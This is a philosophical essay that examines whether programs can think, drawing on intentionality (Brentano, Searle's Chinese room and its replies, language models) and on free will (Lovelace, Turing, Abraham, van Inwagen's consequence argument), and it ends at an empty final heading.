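# Intentionality and freedom of thought as arguments that programs cannot think

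## What the argument says and what its terms mean

The question whether a machine could think is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, writing about Charles Babbage's design for a steam-powered computing engine, held that such a machine could not originate anything and could do only what people know how to order it to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* calls this arguably the first objection to thinking machines. Later critics have often looked for the missing ingredient in one of two places. Human thoughts are about things, and human beings seem free to think about whatever they like. Together these observations give an argument that no computer program can think, however well it performs:

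1. Every thought is about something.
2. A thinker is free to turn to any object: a friend, a prime number, a city that never existed.
3. Rules fix each step that a program takes, or rules and a random draw fix it together.
4. A step that rules fix is not free, and neither is a step that chance decides.
5. So no program thinks.

How much this proves depends on what "about" and "free" mean, and both words are slippery.

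### Thoughts are about things

Premise 1 concerns intentionality, the philosophers' word for aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate it in *Intentionality* by noting that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at, and has no special connection with intending to act. An intention to catch a train is an intentional state, but so are the belief that the train is late and the fear of missing it.

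Medieval philosophers coined the term "intentionality". The German philosopher Franz Brentano revived it in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, to distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of physical science. He wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". Someone who judges affirms or denies something, and someone who loves or desires has something they love or desire. He added that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* identifies three theses in the passage: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; the objects they are directed at have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence"; and all mental states, and only mental states, have this feature. "Brentano's thesis" usually refers to the third.

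Many readers have misunderstood Brentano's term "inexistence". Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, explains that the prefix means "in". The 1874 doctrine was that the object exists in the mental act, and it did not concern objects that don't exist, such as unicorns. Dermot Moran (2013), in *Intentionality*, quotes the footnote in which Brentano traces the idea to Aristotle, who taught that the object of thought is in the thinking intellect, and follows it through Philo, Augustine and Anselm to Aquinas. Only in an appendix of 1911 did Brentano write that the thinker must exist but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". He then doubted whether thinking of something was strictly a relation, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational" instead.

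Premise 1 requires only a small part of this. It covers only thoughts, so it doesn't depend on whether pains and moods are about anything, which philosophers have long disputed. McIntyre and Smith (1989) report in *Theory of Intentionality* that almost all philosophers think it is too strong to claim that every mental state is about something. Brentano himself didn't use his thesis against materialism; according to Crane, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm introduced that use in the 1950s.

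Aboutness is odd in two ways that matter here. The first is that a thought's object, called its intentional object, need not exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond, in Dennett and Haugeland's example, though there has never been one. The Greeks who believed in Poseidon and the children who believe in Santa Claus have different beliefs, though neither Poseidon nor Santa Claus exists. The person who wants the diamond already has the idea of it and still wants the diamond, so the object of the desire is not the idea in the person's head. The object can even be impossible. Anyone who follows the proof that there is no largest prime number has to think about the largest prime number.

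The other oddity is that a person can think of a thing under one description and not under another. McIntyre and Smith use the example of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Queen Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. Marrying differs from wanting in this respect, because once Oedipus had married the queen he had married his mother, whatever he believed. His wanting and his not wanting had the same intentional object, Jocasta herself, but their content differed, since one represented her as the queen and the other as his mother. Content in this sense is what a state represents, as distinct from the neurons, ink or voltages that do the representing.

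Ordinary physical relations have neither oddity. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, there must be a Caesar, and she kisses him however he is described. A cause and its effect must likewise both exist. Since a running program is physically a chain of causes and effects, someone who holds that it thinks has to explain how such a chain could be about a city that never existed. McIntyre and Smith argue that if Brentano was right, the explanation must also show how running a program produces states that are intrinsically about things.

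### Original and derived intentionality

The word "intrinsically" is meant to exclude photographs, maps and sentences, which are also about things, though nobody thinks they have minds.

The usual answer distinguishes two kinds of aboutness. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people who know of him, or at least have beliefs about him, use those marks to communicate. This is derived intentionality, the aboutness that a thing has because thinkers give it a meaning. Original intentionality is the aboutness that a state has without anyone having to interpret it, as a person's thought about Napoleon does on this view. McIntyre and Smith amend Brentano's thesis accordingly: all and only mental phenomena are *intrinsically* intentional.

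Computers then seem to have only derived aboutness, as a map does. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) gives the example of the Chinese characters that Google Translate displays when someone asks it about horses. The characters are in a sense about horses, but some philosophers hold that this is only because people wrote the program and gave the characters their meanings. Dennett and Haugeland reach the same point in stages. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but its aboutness is all derived. If someone puts the text into a computer and turns the index into a system that answers typed questions, the aboutness is still the encyclopedia's, a by-product of how people use it, even though a naive user may feel that there is somebody in there. A chess program goes a little further, since it has a goal of sorts and some of its internal states represent positions on the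 board, but believers in the distinction still consider its aboutness derived.

Dennett and Haugeland present this line of thought to question it. They think it more promising to deny that the mind's own aboutness is original. By contrast, John Searle, whom 1000-Word Philosophy credits with the distinction, argues that a program is purely formal and that form alone does not guarantee content.

### Four senses of "free"

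Premise 2 needs the same care. A woman might, for example, lie awake worrying that her rent will go out before her wages arrive.

*Freedom of range* is the ability to think about any object. She seems to have it, since nothing about her mind restricts her to thinking about rent. She could also think about her sister, the moons of Jupiter or the number 7.

*Freedom of direction* is the ability to decide for oneself what to think about next. Tonight she has very little of it. She resolves to plan the garden, and within a minute she is thinking about the rent again. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mental Actions* makes a similar point with nightmares. Chains on a sleeper's wrists do not limit the sleeper's dreams, but nobody would call having a nightmare a free act. Someone can also direct their thoughts freely and still be limited in what they can think about. On a better night she might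 move her thoughts easily among subjects she knows, but still be unable to turn to quaternions, because she has never come across the idea.

Now she gets up, checks the dates, and sees that her wages arrive on Thursday and the rent goes out on Friday. She concludes that she will be all right. This is *responsiveness to reasons*, meaning that she believes it because the grounds support it. Li, in *Belief, Agency, and the Spontaneity of Consciousness*, describes a view of this kind held by the philosopher Richard Moran, that people make up their minds whether to believe something by assessing whether it is true. People who do this are active in their thinking but have little choice about what they conclude. With the dates in front of her, she could not have concluded the opposite just by deciding to, and doing so would not have helped her.

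The remaining freedom is the *freedom to think otherwise*, the ability to have had a different thought at a given moment. At seven minutes past three she thought about the rent. Could she have thought about Jupiter instead, with her brain, her past and the room exactly as they were? We can't tell from the story. If she could not, she still followed the dates to the right conclusion, and she is no less able to think about Jupiter on another night. It is harder to say whether she could still count as *deciding* what to think about, because some philosophers hold that a real decision requires that one could have decided differently. If she could, but only because a random flicker in her brain might have made her think about Jupiter, then she could have thought otherwise in the barest sense, but she would be no better at steering her thoughts or weighing grounds.

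### Fixed steps and random steps

Premise 3 is easier to state exactly. At any moment a program is in a state, *s*, which includes everything in its memory and its place in its instructions. It receives an input, *x*, and moves to the next state, *s'*.

In a deterministic program the present state and the input fix the next state, so that *s'* = *f*(*s*, *x*), where *f* is the program's rule. Imagine a toy program with three topics, numbered 0 for horses, 1 for prime numbers and 2 for lunch, whose state is the number of its current topic:

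```
f(s, x) = the remainder when s + x is divided by 3
s = 1, x = 1:  s' = 2 (lunch), on every run
```

A randomised program has one more ingredient, a random draw *r*, so that *s'* = *f*(*s*, *x*, *r*). Let *r* be the toss of a coin, 0 for tails and 1 for heads:

```
f(s, x, r) = the remainder when s + x + r is divided by 3
s = 1, x = 1:  s' = 2 (lunch) on tails, s' = 0 (horses) on heads
```

In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that is the theoretical model for digital computers. It fits the first formula because its internal condition and the symbol it is reading determine what it does next. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) also discusses the second kind, a digital computer with a random element.

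Many programs that look random belong to the first kind. They take *r* from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that computes a random-looking series of numbers from a starting number called the seed. If we count the seed and the generator's progress as part of *s*, the formula no longer needs *r*. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) uses this method to turn a probabilistic model machine into a deterministic one.

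Premise 4 makes two claims, which have different sources. The claim that a fixed step is not free applies incompatibilism, the view that freedom cannot exist if earlier causes determine everything. Compatibilism is the view that it can. On this view, an act may be free because it came about in the right way, for instance through the agent's own deliberation, even if nothing else could have happened. *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* sets out the traditional puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: determinism holds, human beings have free will, and determinism and free will are incompatible. Compatibilists reject the third claim.

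Secular Frontier's *I Seem to be Thinking about Alex Rosenberg* (2013) reports that the philosopher Alex Rosenberg defends the claim about chance. In his view, if an uncaused quantum event in the brain set off the chain that led to a choice, the choice would be no freer than a determined one, because it would be something that happened to the person, not something the person did. Rosenberg was writing about human beings, and Premise 4 applies the same reasoning to programs.

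People who defend thinking machines often appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, the belief that it is raining is whatever state rain tends to cause and which, together with a wish to stay dry, leads its owner to look for an umbrella. Either neurons or circuits might fill that role. Computationalism is the related claim that all thought is computation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not imply that all computation is thought, so a computationalist can deny that any existing computer thinks.

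### From aboutness, from freedom, or from both

The numbered version relies on freedom, and premise 1 only explains what the freedom is a freedom to do. Aboutness can also support the conclusion without any appeal to freedom. An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2018) starts from Brentano's claim that all thoughts are about something while no material object is inherently about anything, and infers that machines cannot think at all. Spelled out, this version needs the premises that thoughts have original intentionality and that a program's states have at most derived intentionality. It does not need premises 2 to 4, so if it succeeds, it applies to randomised programs as well as deterministic ones, and would apply even to a program that somehow had free will.

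A critic can also argue from freedom alone. One objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that computers are deterministic systems and so can never have the free will of which people are inwardly aware. A critic who argues this way can grant that a program's states are about things. They need premises 3 and 4 and the claim that thinking requires freedom, and they have to say which freedom they mean. Premise 2 is about freedom of range and direction, while premise 4 is about steps that could not have gone otherwise, or could have done so only by chance. Connecting the two requires a further premise, that nobody has freedom of range or direction without the freedom to think otherwise at each step. A critic who means responsiveness to reasons needs a different premise, that neither a rule nor a random draw could ever lead a program to a conclusion *because* the grounds support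 it.

A critic can use intentionality and freedom as two separate arguments, either of which would be enough if it held. A critic can also link them, as the British philosopher and physician Raymond Tallis does when he bases human freedom on intentionality. Linking them requires a further premise stating which depends on the other, and the choice changes the argument. If freedom requires aboutness, a proof that a program's states are about nothing would also prove the program unfree. If aboutness requires freedom instead, the proof would have to start from premises 3 and 4 and conclude that the program's states are about nothing.

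## The case that a program's states are about nothing

The best-known argument from aboutness does not appeal to freedom. The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, directed it at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers are not told whether he ate the hamburger, but when asked, they say he did not. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer because they held a "script", which was information about what usually happens in restaurants.

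Some enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". It holds that a computer that runs the right program has a mind for that reason alone, whatever the computer is made of. Searle did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

### The Chinese room

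Searle tests the theory by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds do. He knows no Chinese, and he imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He is then given a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response. The rules identify every symbol by its shape, so he can follow them without knowing what any symbol means, or even that the writing is Chinese. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the symbols he returns "answers", and the English rules "the program".

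After a while he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well. In English he knows the story is about a hamburger, but in Chinese he only matches shapes. He has everything that a computer gets from the program and still understands none of the Chinese, so a computer running the same program doesn't understand the story either.

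The English stories serve as a control. The same person gives equally good answers in both languages but understands only English, so understanding can't consist in giving good answers. Strong AI is a claim about every system that runs the right program, so a single exception would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises: if strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese; and Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese.

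Searle was more cautious about whether programs explain human understanding. He admitted he had not shown that his understanding of English was anything other than more symbol-matching, but he found that idea incredible and said nobody had given a reason to believe it.

### The axioms

Searle later set out the reasoning as numbered premises, first in *Can Computers Think?*, a book chapter of 1984, and then in an article for *Scientific American* in 1990, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* In the 1990 version they run roughly as follows:

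1. Computer programs are formal, or "syntactic".
2. Human minds have contents, or "semantics".
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So a program by itself neither amounts to a mind nor guarantees one.

"Formal" here means that the rules refer only to the shapes of symbols. A typical rule is to print a 0, move one square left and erase a 1. The 0s and 1s don't stand for numbers unless someone uses them that way. The second premise is a reminder that thoughts have content.

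The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the room is meant to support. Searle also considers the premise a logical truth, and he adds a second story to show this. Bored with shuffling symbols, he decides to treat them as moves in a game of chess. A woman looking in through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. He goes on shuffling exactly as before. Nothing in the shuffling makes the symbols about restaurants rather than chess or shares, so any aboutness they have is derived.

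Several critics object that a running computer is more than syntax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett points out that a program on a shelf can't even add. When it runs, it organises causes and effects in a physical machine. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

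Searle agrees that real computers have physical powers. His own computers give off heat and a humming noise, and he sees no *logical* reason why a computer could not give off consciousness too, though he thinks the idea scientifically out of the question. But then the hardware would be responsible for the consciousness, and strong AI holds that the hardware doesn't matter. He could say something similar about the cake, since baking one takes the right ingredients as well as a recipe. Dennett and Chalmers think that the organisation a program imposes on its hardware might be enough for a mind. Searle denies that an organisation could be enough if a man following rules, or a set of water pipes, could be organised in the same way.

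The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in the same issue of *Scientific American* that this denial was premature. They imagined someone waving a bar magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot be electromagnetic. That person would be wrong, and they suggested that Searle might be making the same mistake when he concludes that syntax cannot produce understanding because he sees none in his room. Searle replied that light and magnets have physical powers that physicists can investigate, while 0s and 1s considered purely as symbols have none and can bring about only the next step of the program.

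### Why only a machine could think

If programs don't produce thoughts, something else about people must. Searle's answer is the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever in its biology enables it to produce mental states. His clearest example is thirst. A particular peptide makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. He supposes that thoughts about mathematical theorems also have specific biological causes, although he admits that scientists know little about them.

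He therefore adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He concludes that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. In *Can Computers Think?* he compares this with engines. To drive a car at seventy-five miles an hour, a diesel engine needs at least the power output of a petrol engine that does the same, though it may work quite differently inside. Martians with nothing but green slime in their heads could think if the slime had the right powers.

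Searle is known for arguing against thinking computers, but he held that only a machine could think, because brains are machines and so is anything else with the same causal powers. A program is a description rather than a machine, and many different machines can satisfy it, including one that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to build from small stones and a roll of toilet paper. Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched.

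The comparison with rain doesn't settle the question. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculation is arguably a calculation, and the dispute is over whether understanding is more like the storm or the calculation. Searle also doesn't specify the causal powers. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, replied that the brain's chemistry matters, as far as psychology understands it, because of the information it carries. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributed the powers to the patterns of connection between neurons. If either is right, a suitable program might reproduce what matters. Searle's fourth axiom requires only *some* equivalent power, so he has to use the third to rule out this possibility.

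### The systems reply

The man understands no Chinese, but it doesn't follow that nothing does. He is only the processor in a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands the stories.

Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does every calculation in his head, and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still has no idea what the stories are about, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand them either. He adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs might understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. One could object that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely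 alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle".

The best rejoinder disputes the inference that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Jack Copeland, whose 2002 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, observes that a part of a person can do things the person cannot. Modules in the brain solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though few people who catch one could solve the equations. Likewise, something in Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle does not.

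The philosopher David Cole strengthens this argument by imagining a fuller conversation. Schank's programs answered only a few questions about what other people did in restaurants. A system that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and its answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. One program might even answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and deny in each that it knew the other. There would then seem to be two speakers, neither of them Searle. So if running the program creates an understander, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against its existence. Philosophers call this version the virtual mind reply. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany Searle's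 running of the program without affecting his own consciousness.

Copeland and Cole show that "nothing understands" doesn't follow from "the man doesn't understand". But they don't show that anything *does* understand, and Searle complains that the systems reply simply insists on it. The two sides still disagree about the third axiom. Searle's critics won't grant it as a logical truth, and the Chinese room story supports it only weakly, since the man may be the wrong place to look for understanding.

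### The first-person test

Searle wrote in 1980 that it seemed to him "quite obvious" that he would not understand the Chinese. The philosopher Larry Hauser objects to using this as evidence. People who understand a language ordinarily seem to understand it both to others and to themselves, but the man in the room seems fluent to everyone outside while having no sense of understanding. Hauser argues, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on artificial intelligence, that anyone who trusts the man's sense over the observers' judgment has already assumed that private experience decides what a thinker understands. The experiment is supposed to help us choose between theories of mind, but it yields Searle's result only for people who have already rejected the theories it is meant to test. Elsewhere Hauser compares Searle with Descartes, who could clearly imagine existing without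 his body and unsoundly inferred that he could exist without it.

Searle defends the first-person standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, also by Hauser, quotes his maxim "always insist on the first-person point of view". He holds that original intentionality is at least potentially conscious, so a theory that leaves out how things are for the thinker leaves out the mind. He denies that this makes him a dualist, because he also holds that brain processes cause consciousness.

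Hauser's charge is slightly unfair to the original story, because the man would also fail a public test. If someone asked him in English what the Chinese story was about, he couldn't say, though the same question in Chinese would get a good answer from the room. An outside observer has evidence on both sides, so Searle needs a reason to count the English answer and discount the Chinese one. His reason is that nothing counts as understanding unless it is present to the man's own mind, which is the assumption Hauser identified. Someone who doesn't share that assumption has no reason to think the man's English answer settles whether the whole system understands.

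### The robot reply

Other critics accept that the room contains no understanding but attribute this to its isolation from the world. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. The man's symbols have no connection with hamburgers, except through the people outside. These critics argue that if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols might come to be about the things the robot sees and handles.

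Searle first points out that this reply concedes part of his case. If the robot needs causal relations with the world to think, then thinking is not just running a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot's skull. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. In the version in *Can Computers Think?*, the robot picks up a hamburger and the symbol for hamburger comes into the room. He has the symbol, but he doesn't know what caused it, so he can't tell what it means. He argues that the robot's causal relations with the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them.

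Jerry Fodor, a leading advocate of the computational theory of mind, replied in 1980 that Searle had shown that one peculiar causal link fails, the one running through a little man in the robot's head, but not that every link would. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right links were. By 1991 he had largely abandoned this defence, and argued instead that a man who deliberately carries out a program's steps is not running the program in the relevant sense. Searle called this argument perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms.

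Fodor's earlier point is the better one. Searle requires the system to *know* how its symbols are connected with the world before they can mean anything, but people don't seem to meet that requirement. A child can think about dogs without knowing anything about the path from dogs through the retina to the brain. If the right connection can give a state its content whether or not anyone knows about it, the man's ignorance of the camera doesn't show that the symbols are meaningless. Whether there is such a connection is a question for theories of content. Searle is still right on the narrower point that anyone who relies on the robot reply has given up the claim that the program is enough by itself.

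### Determinism, chance and artificial thinkers

None of Searle's axioms concerns determinism. The first requires a program's rules to identify symbols by their shape, whether or not those rules fix every step. If the man in the room had a coin, and some of his rules told him to hand back one symbol on heads and another on tails, he would be running a randomised program but would understand the symbols no better than before. Searle doesn't discuss this case, but the result follows from his premises, because the toss only affects which meaningless symbol comes next.

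Searle's argument does not require human thought to be free from determinism. He explains human thought by biochemical causes, and his four axioms could all be true even if those causes determined every thought a person has. Proving that free will is compatible with determinism would therefore not answer his argument. A critic who thinks that programs cannot think because their steps are fixed also can't cite the Chinese room as support.

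Searle also allows that artificial machines could think. He held that a man-made machine identical to a human being, molecule for molecule, would presumably think, and in 1990 he wrote that "for all we know" a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He considered it "up for grabs" whether anyone would ever build one. When critics told him in 1980 that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers thinking needs, he did not object, but he replied that defending strong AI this way meant abandoning its original claim about programs.

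Searle's Chinese room argument shows at most that nothing thinks *just because* it runs a program. His own wording sometimes goes further. In 1980 he wrote that the programmed computer's understanding is "zero", not partial, although he insisted in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the confusion to two uses of "strong AI", for the claim that computers really think and for the claim that thinking is nothing but computation. Refuting the second claim does not refute the first. To conclude that a particular computer understands nothing, Searle also needs to show that nothing else about it, such as its hardware or its connections with the world, supplies the missing content. He believed this of existing computers, but the argument doesn't prove it.

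### Language models

Schank's team wrote their program and its database by hand, whereas a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network whose numerical settings come from training on vast amounts of text. Searle responded to the case of neural networks long before these systems existed. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one node in a network, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what the Chinese words mean. A single worker can also carry out in sequence any computation that a network carries out in parallel, so the example of one man in a room applies to networks too.

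The same argument can be made about a language model. The model turns text into numbers, does a very long series of calculations on them, and produces a probability for each word or fragment that might come next. The software usually picks one at random using these probabilities. With enough paper, time and dice, a man who knew no Chinese could do all of this for a Chinese conversation. If the model also accepted photographs, he would receive more numbers, as he did from the robot's camera. Searle's defenders can therefore say that better performance is irrelevant. Schank himself moved towards Searle's view. By 2015 he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something", and that IBM's question-answering system Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

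Critics can extend the virtual mind reply just as easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ChatGPT as a familiar example of a virtual agent distinct from the hardware that runs it. It also raises a more general objection. If systems come to use language as proficiently as people in every context, and a thought experiment still leads us to deny that they "really" understand, then real understanding would be something that no test could detect, and it would add nothing to the purposes for which we use language. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder took a middle position in 2023, arguing that chatbots understand some of what they say, in the way that people understand quantum mechanics when they can use its equations to make predictions but don't know why the equations are as they are.

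Asking a model if it understands words doesn't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing could produce either answer whether or not it understood anything. The same entry describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first claimed to understand English words and then, when asked about Searle, agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension.

Searle would answer the point about testing as he answered critics in 1980 who asked how we know that other people understand. He said the issue is what we attribute to them, not how we find out. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that passing a test is all there is to understanding. But in his original thought experiment, Searle did not have to rely on a definition alone, because the man in the room could report, in a language he did understand, that the Chinese meant nothing to him. There is no one inside a language model who could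 give such a report. To apply the argument to a model, Searle's defenders have to assume that it has nothing relevant that the man lacks, which proponents of the systems and robot replies deny.

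## The case that thinking requires free choice

Lovelace's objection to Babbage's engine concerns freedom more than intentionality. She warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, but denied only that it could discover mathematical truths on its own initiative. In the same notes, she pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations.

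### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing first objected that Lovelace knew of only one machine, and that nothing about it showed that a machine could never learn. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any later machine that could learn. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed some teacher planted.

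Turing's best-known reply is that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted that this was largely because he did his calculations of what to expect in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". A critic would say that the surprise came from a creative act by Turing and was no credit to the machine, but he answered that being surprised takes the same creative act whether a man, a book or a machine causes it. He thought the critics wrongly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

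That is a good reply to someone who thinks that following rules can't produce anything unexpected, but a poor one to someone whose worry is freedom. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn from its answers how to predict the next. Yet rules fixed every answer. Oxenberg, in *Why Computers are not Intelligent*, makes the same point with a program X that writes a program Y, which writes an altered X, and so on, with each alteration depending on the input. The programmer may eventually have no idea what the program will do next, but Oxenberg argues that this shows only the limit of her foresight, and that the machine still never decides anything. It branches, executing one instruction or another according to its electronic state.

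Turing had a better answer to Lovelace in his proposal for learning machines. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind rather than an adult's and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, so it would no longer do only what someone knew how to order it to do. But its steps would still follow from its rules and its education. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this determinism is what really troubles many people who repeat Lovelace's objection, but replies that we can't tell by introspection whether choosing is compatible with determinism, so a critic who thinks it isn't needs an argument.

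### Abraham on intelligence without choice

In his 2016 column *What Is Intelligence?*, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham goes further than Lovelace and holds that a thing without free choice has no intelligence at all. He argues that if intelligence were skill at solving hard problems, water would be more intelligent than any physicist, because it takes the right path in every river and bathtub, while physicists can solve the equations that describe its flow only in trivial cases. A mathematician he knew objected that water solves only one problem. Abraham answered that every change in riverbed, temperature or obstacle creates a different problem.

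Abraham concludes that water lacks judgment. In his view, a person decides how to tackle a problem, while water, birds and computers, explicitly including neural networks, do what their structure dictates. He defines intelligence as the ability to decide freely in the correct direction, so the decision must be free, and the better it matches the right answer, the more intelligent the thinker. When a computer's output matches the right answer, he credits the programmer, who did choose. Consciousness doesn't matter to him, since being aware of a mechanical process no more makes it intelligent than watching basketball makes someone an athlete.

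A simpler argument excludes water. The equations describe whatever water does, so water can't get them wrong, and something that can't fail at a task isn't solving a problem, whereas a chess program can lose. Abraham's other example is a sleeper whose twitching hand happens to write out the solution to an equation. The sleeper isn't solving a problem either, because the equation had no influence on the hand. Neither example shows that thinking requires freedom.

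It is also hard to credit a program's decisions to its programmers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which none of its programmers could have done. They deserve credit for choosing a good method, but they did not choose the moves. By Abraham's second measure, how well decisions match the right answers, the moves were better than any the programmers would have found. Objecting that the moves were still not the machine's own assumes the point in dispute.

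One of his readers asked how anybody could know that Einstein's genius came from deliberation. Abraham replied that he assumes it, as he does for any other person. So nothing that people or machines do would reveal who has intelligence in his sense. He also argues that determinism is false, because the concept of intelligence has content and requires free judgment. Another reader agreed that determinism and Abraham's definition can't both be right, but rejected the definition instead. That seems more reasonable, because it would be strange if we could learn whether physics is deterministic from what we mean by "intelligent".

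### The consequence argument

Abraham assumes that a determined choice is not a choice. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued for this in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), and his "consequence argument" is the standard case for incompatibilism. Informally, the argument is that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. We have no choice about either, so we have no choice about what follows from them.

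Van Inwagen wrote about actions, but the argument works equally well for thoughts. Take the woman who lay awake at seven minutes past three thinking about her rent. Let *R* be the statement that she thought about the rent then, *P* a complete description of the world at some moment before she was born, and *L* the laws of nature. Let N(*p*) mean that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. Van Inwagen needs two rules. The first is that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. The second, which he called Beta, is that from N(*p*) and N(if *p* then *q*) one may infer N(*q*). The argument then runs:

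1. If determinism is true, it is a necessary truth that if *P*, then if *L* then *R*.
2. So N(if *P*, then if *L* then *R*), by the first rule.
3. N(*P*), because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
4. So N(if *L* then *R*), by Beta.
5. N(*L*), because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
6. So N(*R*), by Beta again. She had no choice about thinking of the rent.

For a deterministic program, the starting state and the inputs replace *P*, and the rule *f* replaces *L*. The programmer had a choice about *f*, so here N has to mean that *the program* has no choice. With that change, the argument applies even if the rest of the world is not deterministic.

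Beta is the argument's weak point. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson imagined someone who has a coin and doesn't toss it. Nobody has a choice about the fact that it did not land heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same holds for tails. Van Inwagen's rules then imply that nobody has a choice about the fact that it landed neither way, but the owner could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by redefining N. Compatibilists usually dispute what it takes to have a choice instead. Christian List, for example, argues that a person's alternatives belong to psychology, not physics.

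In *Determinism and Mind*, a lecture from the early 1970s, Kenny discusses a shorter incompatibilist argument that he attributes to the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Elizabeth Anscombe. The argument is that my actions are mostly physical movements, so if processes I don't control determine the movements, they determine my actions too. Kenny replies that "can" doesn't transfer from one description of an action to another. He can usually hit a dartboard, and he may sometimes do so by hitting the centre, but it doesn't follow that he can hit the centre. Lucas, who was present, answered that the two descriptions of an action are more closely connected than that. His example was that anyone who could predict the movements of Kenny's arm as he threw chalk at the audience might not know why he was throwing it, but would know that he was not practising Buddhist impassivity.

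Lucas makes the stronger case in this exchange. Kenny's darts example shows that someone may have an ability under one description and lack it under another. It doesn't show how a person could have thought something different if none of their movements, down to the last neuron, could have been different. Kenny's other point is better. He hadn't thrown the chalk thirty seconds earlier, but he could have, and not using a power doesn't take it away. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether this is the power van Inwagen had in mind.

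If van Inwagen is right, the woman wasn't free to think otherwise, but it follows that she wasn't thinking only if thinking requires that freedom. That premise is hard to believe for judgments, since she reasoned well about her wages and rent without being free to conclude the opposite. It is more plausible for choosing what to think about.

Kenny held that a language-user must be able to do things because it wants to, which includes choosing its own long-term goals. He thought the programs he knew had no such goals, so they didn't qualify. He didn't object to determinism itself, and a deterministic program that met his requirement would pass. The biologist C. H. Waddington objected in the discussion that slaves have no choice of goals and still use language well enough. Kenny answered that a speaker only has to be *capable* of choosing.

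### Grounds and causes

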